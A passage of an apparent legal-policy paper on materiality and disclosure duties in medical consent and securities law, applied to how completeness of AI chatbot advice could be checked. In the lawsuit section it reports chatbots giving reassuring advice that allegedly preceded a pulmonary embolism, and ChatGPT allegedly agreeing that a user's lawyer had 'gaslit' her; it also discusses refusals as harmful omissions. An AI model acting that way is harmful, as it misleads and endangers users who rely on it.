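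The D.C. Circuit left it to a jury at a new trial to decide whether a 1% risk of paralysis was material, much as the Supreme Court later did with the omissions in *TSC*.

### Exceptions and causation

A doctor has no duty to describe dangers that people of average sophistication know about, such as infection after surgery, or that the patient already knows about. The "total mix" test in securities law is similar in that it also takes account of information people already have. A doctor also cannot disclose a risk he does not know about, although he may be at fault for not knowing.

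In an emergency, a doctor may treat an unconscious patient without disclosure if waiting would do more harm than the treatment might, but should try to get a relative's consent if there is time. Under the therapeutic privilege, a doctor may also withhold a risk when disclosing it would seriously threaten the patient's well-being, such as by leaving her too distraught to decide rationally. Robinson worried that this privilege could "devour the disclosure rule itself", so he held that a doctor may not keep quiet merely because the patient might refuse treatment the doctor thinks she needs. The doctor must also produce evidence that the privilege applies, and Spence's general view that warnings put patients off surgery was not enough.

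To win, a patient must show that the doctor withheld a material risk, that the risk occurred and caused harm, and that disclosure would have changed the decision. Robinson judged that last point by what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided, rather than by the patient's own testimony, because someone who has just been paralysed will naturally believe she would have refused. This test is stricter than the one for materiality. A patient may lose because a prudent person would have accepted the operation anyway, even though the doctor should have mentioned the risk. A failed claim is therefore poor evidence that the omitted fact was immaterial.

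### The particular patient

Courts in other countries also turned away from the professional standard. In *Reibl v. Hughes* (1980), which concerned an operation with a 10% risk of stroke, the Supreme Court of Canada distinguished whether a doctor had met professional standards from whether the patient had a right to know the risks. The High Court of Australia took a similar approach in *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992). The patient was already blind in one eye and had asked anxiously about risks. Surgery carried a risk of about 1 in 14,000 of a complication that could blind her other eye.

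The Australian judges kept the reasonable-patient test but added a second way for a risk to be material. A doctor must also disclose a risk if he knows, or should know, that this particular patient would be likely to attach significance to it. This matters when a patient's concerns are unusual. Suppose a neck operation occasionally leaves a slight hoarseness that a reasonable patient would not mind, but one patient has told her surgeon that she sings in a choir and could not bear to stop. The surgeon would have to tell her about the hoarseness.

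The UK Supreme Court adopted both parts of this test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who was expecting her first baby in 1999, was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to make babies larger. In a vaginal birth, a diabetic mother had a 9% to 10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, did not tell her about this risk. Most such births end without serious injury to the baby, and McLellan believed that if she mentioned it, "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she did not think was in women's interests.

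Montgomery's baby became stuck. It took 12 minutes to deliver him, and the lack of oxygen caused cerebral palsy. The Scottish courts rejected her claim because responsible doctors supported McLellan's silence. The courts recognised an exception for patients who ask about risks, but Montgomery had said only that she was worried about the size of her baby and whether she could deliver him, and they did not count that as a specific question.

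Lord Kerr and Lord Reed, who wrote the main judgment, objected that a duty that depends on questions gives the least information to the patients who most need it, because patients who know less about a danger are less able to ask about it. Chatbot users are in much the same position. A user who has never heard of shoulder dystocia cannot ask about it, and a checker that tested only whether an answer dealt with the user's question would not detect the omission.

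The judges also objected that the professional standard would excuse differences between doctors that had nothing to do with science. Two obstetricians might agree entirely about the risks of vaginal birth and still disagree about how much say a patient should have. Lady Hale, who agreed with the result, suspected that McLellan preferred vaginal birth partly for moral reasons. Patients may reasonably weigh such things differently from their doctors, and some would accept a greater medical risk to give birth naturally.

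### Why the court refused to use percentages

The UK Supreme Court held that percentages alone cannot determine whether a risk is material. Materiality also depends on the nature of the risk, how an injury would affect the patient's life, how much she wants the benefits of the treatment, and what the alternatives and their risks are. The judgment quotes an earlier case about a woman who caught chickenpox during pregnancy, with a roughly 1% risk that her baby would have significant brain damage. A doctor might consider that risk small, while the mother might notice that it had doubled the ordinary risk.

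*Montgomery* shows another difficulty with percentages. The risk of shoulder dystocia was 9% to 10%, but the risk of temporary or permanent damage to the nerves of the baby's arm was about 0.2%, and the risk of death or cerebral palsy from a trapped umbilical cord was less than 0.1%. The Scottish courts considered the chance of grave injury to the baby and found it too small to require a warning. The Supreme Court considered the chance of shoulder dystocia itself, which was also an emergency for the mother, with risks of heavy bleeding and severe tearing. Any threshold between 0.2% and 9% would have given opposite answers depending on which event one counted. A programmer who set a threshold would also have to decide how to describe each risk.

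McLellan had used a threshold for offering a caesarean, though not for disclosure. She would have offered Montgomery one if she had expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kilograms. She estimated 3.9 kilograms, but that was the weight at 38 weeks, and she planned to induce labour five days after that. She later accepted that the correct estimate would have been over 4 kilograms. The ultrasound measurement also had a 10% margin of error either way, which she ignored because allowing for it would have meant a caesarean for "virtually all diabetics".

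Lord Kerr and Lord Reed accepted that their test would make the outcome of lawsuits less predictable, but they thought some unpredictability was tolerable if it protected patients from risks they would have chosen to avoid. That may be reasonable for a court, which can hear from the doctor and the patient after the event. Unpredictability is harder to accept in a criterion meant mainly to settle in advance what an answer must contain.

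The court also wanted doctors to have a dialogue with their patients, and "bombarding" patients with technical information or getting a signature on a form is no substitute. *Canterbury*, by contrast, judges what the doctor said and accepts that some patients will not fully understand a reasonable explanation. Ginsberg (2019), in *Informed Consent*, says American consent law is mainly about disclosure, while doctors think of consent as a process of communication. He also doubts that consent is often truly informed, because appointments are short, many people have trouble understanding health information, and many patients prefer to leave decisions to the doctor. Hall (2024) quotes a commission that doubted whether law could fully bring about shared decisions between doctors and patients. The American approach is easier for a checker to apply, because the checker can read the answer but cannot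 directly tell what the user understood.

### Which alternatives count

*Montgomery* requires doctors to discuss reasonable alternative treatments as well as material risks, but it did not settle who decides which alternatives are reasonable. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court returned to the professional standard to answer that question.

Neil McCulloch was twice admitted to hospital with chest pains. Dr Labinjoh, a cardiologist, considered whether he had pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart that doctors commonly treat with anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. She did not prescribe one because the diagnosis was unclear and he told her he was not in pain. He died the day after leaving hospital. His family argued that Labinjoh should have told him about the drugs so that he could choose. The medical experts disagreed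 about whether the drugs were appropriate for a patient without pain, and the trial judge found neither side unreasonable.

The court unanimously ruled against the family. A doctor may leave out a treatment that she considers unreasonable for the patient if a responsible body of medical opinion supports her. The judges gave the example of a diagnosis with ten possible treatments, each accepted by some responsible doctors. If the patient's doctor properly considers only four of them reasonable, she must describe all four, with their advantages, disadvantages and material risks. She must also discuss having no treatment, if that is reasonable. She need not mention the other six, even if she knows that other responsible doctors would offer them.

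The court mainly argued that identifying suitable treatments takes medical skill, just as identifying risks does. The family's view might require a doctor to tell a patient about a treatment she thought clinically wrong for him. The judges also feared that doctors would list every conceivable option to protect themselves, since they could not predict which ones a court would later call reasonable.

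The family's lawyers replied that this would leave the patient's right to choose with little substance. *Disappointingly clinical*, a commentary on the decision, calls it inconsistent with *Montgomery* and warns that it could undo much of the progress made there. The objection has some force, because McCulloch could have asked for a second opinion if he had known that doctors disagreed, and under this ruling he had no right to be told. But a rule requiring doctors to mention every treatment that some colleague supports would also need a limit, and it is hard to see how a patient could set one without medical help.

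A checker that followed *McCulloch* would have to accept more than one complete answer to the same question, because two doctors could give the same patient different lists of treatments and both comply with the law. Specialists would first have to identify the acceptable treatments, much as they rated possible actions in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. The patient's perspective would then determine which risks of those treatments the answer had to include.

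### The division among American states

American states remain divided between the two standards. *Canterbury* was never binding on state courts, which decide most malpractice law. Ginsberg describes a 2010 decision in which a federal appeals court treated Wyoming as a professional-standard state, where doctors must disclose only the risks that a reasonable practitioner with similar training would disclose. *Reasonable-Person Standard*, an undated guide from Louisiana State University's law school, says the patient standard is spreading. It predicts that the practical difference between the standards will shrink, because specialists testify to national norms, which doctors in patient-standard states will raise.

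The guide also suggests that juries applying the patient standard will lean towards disclosure. Each juror can think of something she would have wanted to know, and is more likely to add it than to call another juror's concern unreasonable. If so, a group asked what a reasonable patient would want may list more than any one member would need.

Kohn (2024), discussing a new restatement of malpractice law, objects to letting professional practice determine what doctors must disclose. This makes lawsuits more expensive because patients need expert witnesses, and it conflicts with the main purpose of informed consent, which is to let patients decide for themselves. The American Law Institute, whose restatements summarise American law for judges, approved the final version in May 2024 (American Law Institute, *Torts*, 2024). *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* describes the restatement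 as moving away from custom in judging medical care generally, so that juries can sometimes find a customary practice inadequate.

States also disagree about which subjects the duty covers, such as a surgeon's experience. According to Ginsberg, Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2001 that information about the doctor personally is irrelevant to informed consent, even if the patient asks for it. New Jersey's highest court held the next year that a doctor who exaggerated his experience could face a consent claim, but only if his actual experience meant a significantly greater risk from the procedure. The dispute resembles the one over whether a reasonable investor may care about anything besides financial returns.

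### Patients and investors compared

The patient and investor tests set nearly the same standard for when a missing fact matters, but for different kinds of communication. A company has to write its proxy statement for an imagined investor. Because a doctor speaks to one patient, courts could take account of that patient's health and circumstances and, in Australia and Britain, her known concerns. Chatbots fall between the two, because a developer sets requirements for millions of users but each answer goes to one of them. A checker that sees only a single question has to imagine a typical user, as a company does with an investor. If it sees the whole conversation, it could also look for concerns the user has mentioned.

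The patient test applies when a patient is deciding whether to have a treatment the doctor has proposed. The shareholders in *TSC* also had a single plan to vote on, but *Basic* extended the investor test to people who might buy or sell on any day. People often consult chatbots before they have a particular decision in mind. Someone who asks what causes back pain, for example, may not be considering surgery. To identify the material risks, a checker would first have to guess which decision the answer might influence.

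Patients and doctors can question each other, whereas shareholders can't question a proxy statement. It is fair to hold a doctor responsible for what he should have known about a patient because he could have asked. A chatbot can ask too. If a woman asks whether to plan a vaginal birth and the chatbot doesn't know she has diabetes, a list of the usual risks may leave out the one that matters most to her. Under a test modelled on *Montgomery*, the chatbot might be at fault for not asking about her health. A checker that compared its answer with a fixed list of facts would not detect that failure.

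The two fields also differ in who has the missing information. In *TSC*, the lower valuation of the warrants was in a letter from the bank, so nobody could have discovered it by reading the proxy statement. Medical risks are mostly in textbooks and journals, where an outside checker can find them. But the patient knows things the doctor does not, including what she already understands, what she fears and what she hopes to gain. These make up much of her total mix, whereas an investor's consists largely of public documents. Investment advice from a chatbot is usually more like the medical case. For example, anyone can look up the advice to hold shares for five years, but only the user knows that she needs the money in two years.

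## Who has a duty to speak, and whether AI advisers have one

The risk that shares will fall within two years is material to the saver who will need her deposit by then. But materiality alone does not oblige anyone to tell her, because the law imposes a duty to speak only in particular circumstances. For example, a person who has already spoken may have to add a fact so that his words do not mislead, and a professional adviser takes on duties to a client.

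### Half-truths and pure omissions

The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished these situations in a case about fuel oil. A subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation stored liquids, including a heavy oil that typically contains close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a regulation capping the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for the heavy oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%.

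Moab Partners, an investor in Macquarie Infrastructure, sued the company under Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the SEC's anti-fraud rule that covers false statements and omissions. Moab argued that Macquarie had a duty to disclose an international cap on sulfur in shipping fuel under Item 303, an SEC regulation that requires companies to report known trends reasonably likely to have a material effect on their revenue or income. An appeals court agreed that a breach of Item 303 could support the claim by itself. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Rule 10b-5(b) prohibits leaving out a material fact needed to keep the "statements made" from being misleading, so an investor must first identify a statement that the omission made misleading.

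The Court described a half-truth as a true statement that leaves out critical qualifying information. Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"* quotes the opinion's definition of a pure omission, which is complete silence in circumstances that don't give the silence a "particular meaning". Justice Sotomayor gave the example of a child who ate a whole cake. He makes a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents, and he tells a half-truth if he says only that he had dessert. Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions.

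Congress wrote a different provision for registration statements, which companies file with the SEC before they sell securities to the public. Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 creates liability when a registration statement omits a material fact "required to be stated therein", even if nothing else in it is misleading. The Court reasoned that this clause would be redundant if every missing required fact counted as a half-truth. The SEC can still penalise a company that breaches Item 303, whether or not investors can sue.

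Suppose the saver asks a chatbot where to put her deposit, and it replies that shares have usually beaten savings accounts over the long run. That is true, but it is a half-truth for someone with two years to invest. Refusing to discuss investments at all would have been a pure omission. Advice seldom involves complete silence, so a lawyer could try to present almost any gap in an answer as a half-truth. The Court left open how far that argument can go, because it declined to decide what counts as a statement or when one is misleading as a half-truth.

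A checker can look for half-truths by reading the answer and asking which missing facts would change the impression it gives. A pure omission leaves nothing in the answer to start from, so the checker needs a separate list of required subjects, like the one investors have in Item 303.

In *The Dog That Didn't Bark and the AI Program*, Kaswell, a securities lawyer, describes giving the Macquarie opinion to an unnamed AI tool in 2024 and asking for the difference between Section 11 and Rule 10b-5. The answer accurately paraphrased both provisions, describing Section 11 as dealing mainly with false statements or omissions in registration statements and Rule 10b-5 as covering deceptive practices more broadly. But it left out the point of the case, which was that Rule 10b-5(b) does not reach pure omissions. One question to a 2024 tool doesn't show what current models can do, but the answer is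 a good example of one that contains no obvious false statement and still omits what the reader most needed. However, Kaswell's question did not mention omissions, and a student who wanted a general overview might have been satisfied.

### Investment advisers and their software

Macquarie was not advising the people who bought its shares. American investment advisers are fiduciaries, which means they must act in their clients' interests, and they have a duty to disclose even if they have said nothing misleading. In the leading case, *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the publisher of an investment newsletter had bought shares shortly before recommending them and sold them when the price rose, without telling subscribers. The Supreme Court held that advisers owe their clients "full and fair disclosure of all material facts".

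In a 2019 interpretation of this duty, the SEC added that an adviser must have a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives. With a retail client, that means asking about her finances, experience and goals. An adviser who recommended shares to the saver without asking when she needed the money could not excuse himself by saying she never mentioned it.

The SEC has applied the same duty to robo-advisers, firms that use software to choose and manage clients' investments. In 2017 its staff advised these firms to explain that an algorithm manages the account, describe the algorithm's assumptions and limits, and say when humans might override it. The staff also warned that an online questionnaire might collect too little information for suitable advice, or let clients contradict themselves without noticing. Because the duty fell on the firm, nobody had to decide whether software can be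 a fiduciary.

In 2022 three subsidiaries of the broker Charles Schwab paid $187 million to settle SEC charges over their robo-adviser. According to the SEC, they told clients that a disciplined method determined how much of each portfolio to keep in cash, but did not disclose that their own analyses showed the cash would lower returns under most market conditions. The SEC also said Schwab profited by lending the cash through an affiliated bank. Because the omission made the subsidiaries' statement a half-truth, the case did not test how much more a fiduciary must disclose. The SEC proposed a rule in 2023 on conflicts of interest in predictive software but withdrew it in 2025, which left robo-advisers under the general fiduciary duty.

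These duties do not clearly apply to a general-purpose chatbot. The federal statute defines an investment adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, and it excludes genuine publishers. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to newsletters because they gave every reader the same impersonal advice. A chatbot that tailors its answer to one person's savings looks less like a newsletter. But its developer could argue that the company is not in the business of advising on securities, because the product it sells also writes poems and computer code.

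### Doctors, and whether they must disclose that they used AI

A doctor's duty to disclose also depends on a relationship. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023) quotes a definition under which a physician, by entering a relationship with a patient, agrees to explain treatment options and obtain informed consent. A doctor who uses AI to read a scan or suggest a diagnosis may also need to tell the patient about that use.

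Hatherley argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2024 that doctors have no general ethical obligation to tell patients when they use AI. He rejected several arguments for such an obligation, including the argument that AI use is material to patients' decisions. He also worried that disclosure would give doctors and hospitals a way to avoid accountability when they misuse the software. Cohen concluded in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that American doctors are unlikely to be legally liable for staying silent in most cases, with exceptions such as when the patient asks or when the AI has an outsized role in the decision.

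Practising lawyers tend to be more cautious. *AI in Health Care*, a 2026 client alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, recommends that providers tell patients when they use AI, what its limits are, that it is not a licensed provider and how it processes their data. The firm is advising clients on how to avoid lawsuits, and cites no decision that requires all of these disclosures. Legislators can settle the question more directly, as Texas did in 2025 with a law requiring practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis.

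The reasonable-patient test does not clearly favour either side. Most patients would not expect to hear which textbook their doctor consulted, and software that merely confirms a diagnosis may be no more significant. But if the software misses tumours that a radiologist would find, the case for disclosure is much stronger because using it affects the risk to the patient. New Jersey's highest court used similar reasoning about surgeons who exaggerate their experience.

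### The argument from voluntary undertaking

A company that offers a general chatbot does not ordinarily accept patients. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). Gringras argues in *Defensive AI*, a draft law article based on his benchmark, that such companies have taken on a duty anyway.

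He starts from the rule that American law generally does not require a stranger to rescue anyone. Section 323 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, describes an exception for people who begin to help. Someone who takes on services that he should recognise as necessary to protect another person must perform them with reasonable care. He is liable for physical harm if his carelessness increases the risk of that harm, or if the other person is harmed because she relied on him.

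Gringras imagines a woman who tells a chatbot that she has persistent headaches, trouble with her peripheral vision and unexplained weight loss. These can be signs of a pituitary tumour, and she needs a brain scan. The chatbot replies that headaches are common, that screens cause eye strain and that she might see a doctor if the symptoms continue. When a physician describes the same symptoms, the chatbot warns of a tumour and recommends urgent tests. Gringras argues that the company had no duty to answer health questions, but that once it did, the reassuring answer left the woman worse off than no answer would have. Without an answer, she would still have been worried enough to see a doctor.

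He compares this to *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros.* (1935), in which a woman fell ill in a department store. Staff moved her to the store's infirmary, where she died six hours later. The store had owed her no medical care, but by moving her out of sight it had kept anyone else from calling an ambulance. In *Florence v. Goldberg* (1978), New York police had supplied a crossing guard for long enough that parents let their children walk to school alone. One day the guard was absent and a car hit a child. The city was liable because parents had relied on the guard, much as users may rely on a chatbot that its developer promotes for health questions.

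Gringras thinks Section 323 also makes it easier to prove that an omission caused harm, since some courts have accepted proof that carelessness increased the risk. Some courts also allow a patient to recover damages for a lost chance of survival. In one case, a delayed diagnosis reduced a man's chance of survival from 39% to 25%, and the court allowed a claim for the difference. Chatbot cases also have a transcript, whereas courts in consent cases often depend on what the doctor and patient remember. Gringras calls that record "necessarily perfect", which goes too far, because a transcript preserves what the chatbot wrote but not what the user already knew or how she understood it.

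Gringras limits this duty to the service a company undertook, in reply to the objection that the duty would also cover encyclopaedias and search engines, which omit medical facts all the time. Several paragraphs of analysis addressed to "you" are a different service from a page of links. This reply is reasonable, but it also gives developers a defence. A company could design its chatbot to offer only general information and a referral, then argue that it never undertook to assess anyone's symptoms.

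The claim that a partial answer is worse than none also needs evidence about what users do next. ArentFox Schiff describes a randomised study by the Oxford Internet Institute in which people who used chatbots chose the right course of action less than half the time, no better than with a Google search. If users would otherwise have turned to a search engine rather than a doctor, the chatbot's answer may not have increased their risk. The chatbots identified the condition in 94% of cases when researchers gave them the full details. Much of the error arose because users left out symptoms and the chatbots did not ask about them, which Gringras's theory of deliberate withholding does not explain.

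His theory also depends on the system having recognised the danger and withheld the warning. A complete answer to a physician shows that the model can produce the warning, but not that it reached the same conclusion when a layperson described the symptoms, especially if the physician's more technical wording made the diagnosis easier to find.

Developers might claim immunity under Section 230, a federal statute that protects websites from liability for other people's content. Gringras answers that a chatbot's output is the developer's own content. Developers might also cite a 1991 decision that a publisher was not strictly liable for a mushroom guide whose readers had been poisoned. Gringras distinguishes that case because the publisher had neither written nor edited the book, while an AI developer controls how its model generates answers.

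Even if courts accepted all of this, the duty would be narrower than a completeness requirement. Section 323 covers only physical harm, so the saver who lost part of her deposit could not rely on it. It also requires reasonable care, which does not settle what facts a careful answer would include. Gringras found no legal defect in his argument but acknowledges that he cannot say whether courts will adopt it.

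### The lawsuits so far

In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor, filed the suit closest to Gringras's scenario, against OpenAI. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he had asked ChatGPT about his health for months, and it advised him to rest in a recliner and limit his movement. In July 2025 he told it about tenderness in his groin, and it replied that this was "not something dangerous". Hours later he had a massive pulmonary embolism (blood clots blocking the arteries in the lungs). His doctors thought his immobility had probably caused it.

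The complaint describes omissions as well as bad advice. When Winters asked about a numb thigh in October 2024, ChatGPT told him when to seek medical attention and recommended seeing a healthcare provider. As his conversations grew longer, such reminders allegedly became rarer. But the failure-to-warn claims mainly concern warnings OpenAI should have given about its product, such as a warning about the danger of relying on it for medical advice. A court could uphold these claims without deciding which facts ChatGPT should have included in any particular answer.

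Winters claims negligent undertaking, but only against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The complaint alleges that Altman took charge of safety work before the model's release and cut it to a matter of days. Gringras instead argues that a company undertakes a duty by answering a health question. The remedies also conflict. Winters seeks a court order requiring refusals that users cannot circumvent whenever someone asks for a diagnosis or treatment. Gringras wants chatbots to give patients the same information they give doctors, and his benchmark counts many refusals as harmful omissions.

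Other suits are also not mainly about incomplete answers. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that the company made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states cite dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice as examples of harm. In a separate case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That dispute concerns warnings that might have protected other people, rather than what a user needed for his own decision.

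*Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in Chicago in March 2026, concerns legal advice. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim with the insurer Nippon Life. A year later, her lawyer told her that the release she had signed barred her from reopening the case. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes Nippon's allegations that she gave ChatGPT the lawyer's letters and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and that ChatGPT said he had, so she fired him and used it to write more than 60 court filings. Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, assisting an abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence.

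OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and that software which predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent that two of the claims require. Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, which is responsible for its own product. The case was still pending as of 9 October. The dispute over knowledge could matter for omissions too, because a plaintiff alleging fraud over a half-truth must ordinarily prove that the speaker knew it was misleading.

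A win for Nippon would establish little about what a chatbot must tell its users. The insurer is suing over harm to itself, and licensing laws prohibit unqualified people from giving legal advice, however complete the advice is. Dela Torre's lawyer had also told her about the release, so its effect was already part of the total mix of information available to her, even if ChatGPT never mentioned it.

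Courts have given little guidance on the underlying duty. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reported in January 2026 that they had not adopted any general theory of duty or defect for AI products. Gringras relies on *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's death, and says the judge held that a chatbot is a product. Mondaq says the judge left that question open. The ruling let the product claims proceed only to the extent that they arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. Omitting a fact from an answer could count as either a defect or expression, and the parties settled before the court decided the merits.

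### Legal standards as design goals

A developer could build a duty of disclosure into its chatbot without waiting for a court to impose one. Nay (2022) argues in *Law Informs Code* that legal standards are useful for this because nobody can write instructions for every situation an AI system will meet. Contract drafters have the same problem, and the law fills the gaps with standards such as a fiduciary's duty of loyalty. Thousands of court decisions show how those standards apply to particular facts, and Nay proposes that AI systems learn from them.

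Nay tested part of this idea in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023). He used court opinions to create thousands of questions about whether conduct was consistent with fiduciary obligations. OpenAI's latest model at the time got 78% right, its predecessor 73%, and a model from 2020 only 27%, which was worse than guessing. These models are now very old, so their scores are mainly evidence that the skill improved with general ability. The test was also easier than advising a client. A judge writing an opinion has already selected the relevant facts and usually describes them in a way that supports the result, while an adviser must work out which facts matter before anything has gone wrong.

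In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose a broader programme of designing AI systems to comply with legal rules, using methods of legal interpretation to guide the systems' reasoning, and borrowing legal structures to make them more trustworthy. Agency law, for example, has long dealt with people who act on someone else's behalf and might put their own interests first. The paper is a research agenda and does not test whether any of these methods would make advice more complete.

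The main objection is that a legal standard works partly because of the institutions around it. An investment adviser who is unsure whether to disclose a conflict can consult a lawyer, and knows that a regulator may later disagree. If a developer simply instructs a chatbot to disclose every material fact, the model must decide what is material, and no independent check would catch a fact it missed. Someone outside the system would still have to turn the standard into requirements specific enough to check.

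## Where the law uses lists and thresholds instead

American regulators have tried to make parts of both legal standards specific enough to check. The SEC tells companies which subjects their reports must cover, and a panel in Texas lists the risks that doctors should mention before particular procedures. The reasonableness test still governs much of what these lists leave out.

### Regulation S-K

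Regulation S-K contains most of the SEC's disclosure rules for the parts of a company's reports outside the financial statements. Lawyers call each of its specific requirements a line item. For example, Item 101 requires a description of the business, and Item 402 requires the company to disclose what it pays its top executives. A checker can confirm that a report contains a table of executive pay without deciding whether any investor cares about it.

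Other line items are harder to check because they include the word "material". Item 103 covers only material lawsuits, and Item 303, the rule on trends that Macquarie allegedly breached, has a similar limit. Georgiev (2017) explains in *Too Big to Disclose* that the SEC uses materiality both to keep trivial information out of some line items and to fill gaps when something important happens that the rules did not anticipate.

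The SEC has a catch-all rule for gaps in its line items. In addition to what the line items require, a company must disclose any material information needed to keep its required statements from being misleading. Like the rule against half-truths in *Macquarie*, this duty depends on what the company has said. The catch-all does not require a company to mention a subject that no line item covers if leaving it out does not make the rest of the report misleading.

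### The 5% rule of thumb

Accountants face a similar problem when they must decide whether an error in a company's accounts is important enough to correct. Many have used a rule of thumb that an error below 5%, usually of earnings, is immaterial unless it involves something egregious, such as theft by senior managers.

The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) allows accountants to use the 5% figure as a first step, but states that exclusive reliance on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". The staff applied the reasonable-investor test from *TSC* and listed nine circumstances that could make a small error material, including when the error hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, involves a breach of a loan agreement or increases managers' pay.

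Suppose a company with 100 million shares reports a profit of $50 million, but its accountants left out $1 million of expenses. The error is 2% of the reported profit, well under the threshold. It also has these effects:

| | As reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | $50 million | $49 million |
| Earnings per share | 50 cents | 49 cents |
| Analysts' forecast of 50 cents | Met | Missed |
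| Managers' bonus, due at $50 million | Paid | Not owed |
| Bank loan requiring a profit of at least $49.5 million | In compliance | In breach |

An investor would probably want to know that the bank may be able to demand repayment and that the managers received bonuses they had not earned. If analysts had expected 45 cents, and neither the bonus nor the loan depended on profit, the same $1 million would probably be immaterial. A checker would need the forecasts, the bonus plan and the loan agreement, as well as the accounts, to tell these cases apart.

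A percentage also depends on the denominator. Suppose a company with $1 billion in revenue lost $500,000 but reported a $500,000 profit because of a $1 million error. The error is 0.1% of revenue and 200% of reported profit. An accountant who measured it only against revenue would miss that it turned a loss into a profit, which is another circumstance on the SEC staff's list.

The staff were also concerned that managers who know the threshold can deliberately misstate earnings by an amount just under it. They thought investors would care about this, and that a deliberate error is itself evidence of materiality, because managers would be unlikely to change a figure they expected investors to ignore. Any published threshold for AI advice would give developers a similar opportunity to stay just under it.

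The bulletin lists nine circumstances but does not assign them weights or treat the list as exhaustive. It quotes the body that sets American accounting standards, which had earlier concluded that no general formula could capture everything that goes into "an experienced human judgment".

In *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (2019), Acito, Burks and Johnson studied how companies used this freedom. They read the explanations that managers gave the SEC in 108 cases where its staff had asked about an error disclosed between 2009 and 2015. About half of the explanations showed that the error had misstated earnings by at least 23.7% in some period, yet managers usually concluded that the error was immaterial. They were using their judgment to dismiss large errors, although the staff had written the bulletin to stop companies from dismissing small ones too easily.

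Some managers had good reasons for calling errors above 5% of earnings immaterial. When a company barely breaks even, a trivial error can be a large percentage of its earnings, and unusually low earnings accounted for about half of the periods in which errors exceeded 5%. But Acito and colleagues found that 17% to 26% of managers' claims about unusually low earnings were doubtful given the company's other periods, and the SEC challenged none of them. About 40% of the explanations admitted that at least one of the nine circumstances was present and still called the error immaterial. The SEC challenged only about 16% of all explanations. Its staff tend to ask about difficult cases, so typical errors are probably smaller, but the findings suggest that a list of circumstances without weights restrains managers very little.

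### Large companies and relative size

A percentage threshold rises with the size of the company. Georgiev argues that the materiality test has the same effect even without a fixed percentage, because courts and companies judge a fact's importance relative to the rest of the business. The largest companies can therefore legally leave out matters that would be enormous at a smaller company.

In 2011, Microsoft agreed to buy the internet phone company Skype for $8.5 billion, its largest deal yet. It announced the purchase but did not file the agreement with the SEC or report its key terms, which the rules require for a material acquisition. Over ten years, Microsoft disclosed none of its agreements to buy 76 private companies, two of which later led to $13 billion in write-offs. Berkshire Hathaway, which owns insurers, railroads and utilities, did not describe a single lawsuit individually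 in five years of reports. Google disclosed that it spent $12.3 billion on research and development in 2015, but not which projects it funded. The companies did not give their reasons, but Georgiev infers that they considered these matters immaterial.

They may have been right. If a company worth $200 billion loses $2 billion on a bad acquisition, someone with $10,000 in its shares loses about $100. She would lose the same amount if a company worth $2 billion lost $20 million. So an investor choosing whether to buy shares in a company has good reason to judge its losses relative to its size.

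But someone who owns a fund that tracks the whole market loses 100 times as much from the $2 billion loss as from the $20 million loss, because the fund has far more money in the larger company. Georgiev points out that the 100 largest companies made up about half of the American stock market by value. He also argues that secrecy gives them an advantage over smaller rivals, which may have to reveal similar deals and projects.

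Georgiev would keep the materiality test but add dollar thresholds, which the SEC would update periodically. A company would have to disclose any acquisition above the threshold, however large the company was. Compliance would be easy to check, but the SEC would have to choose the figure, which depends partly on whether the rule is meant to protect investors who hold shares in one company or investors who hold shares in all of them. A threshold for financial advice would raise a similar question, since a £500 fee matters more to someone with £5,000 in savings than to someone with £500,000.

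### The 2026 reform of Regulation S-K

The SEC is now considering whether to rely less on line items. In January 2026 its chairman ordered a review of Regulation S-K and asked for comments by 13 April. Atkins (2026) wrote in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* that the rules had grown enormously and now elicit a great deal of plainly immaterial information.

Several law firms suggested a "materiality overlay", which would let a company omit immaterial information even if a line item requires it. In his July speech, Atkins said this might be helpful. The SEC cannot write line items that are material to investors in every company, and a useful item may become irrelevant as businesses change. If investors wanted something the rules no longer required, he expected market pressure to lead companies to provide it. Some supporters would make an exception for executive pay.

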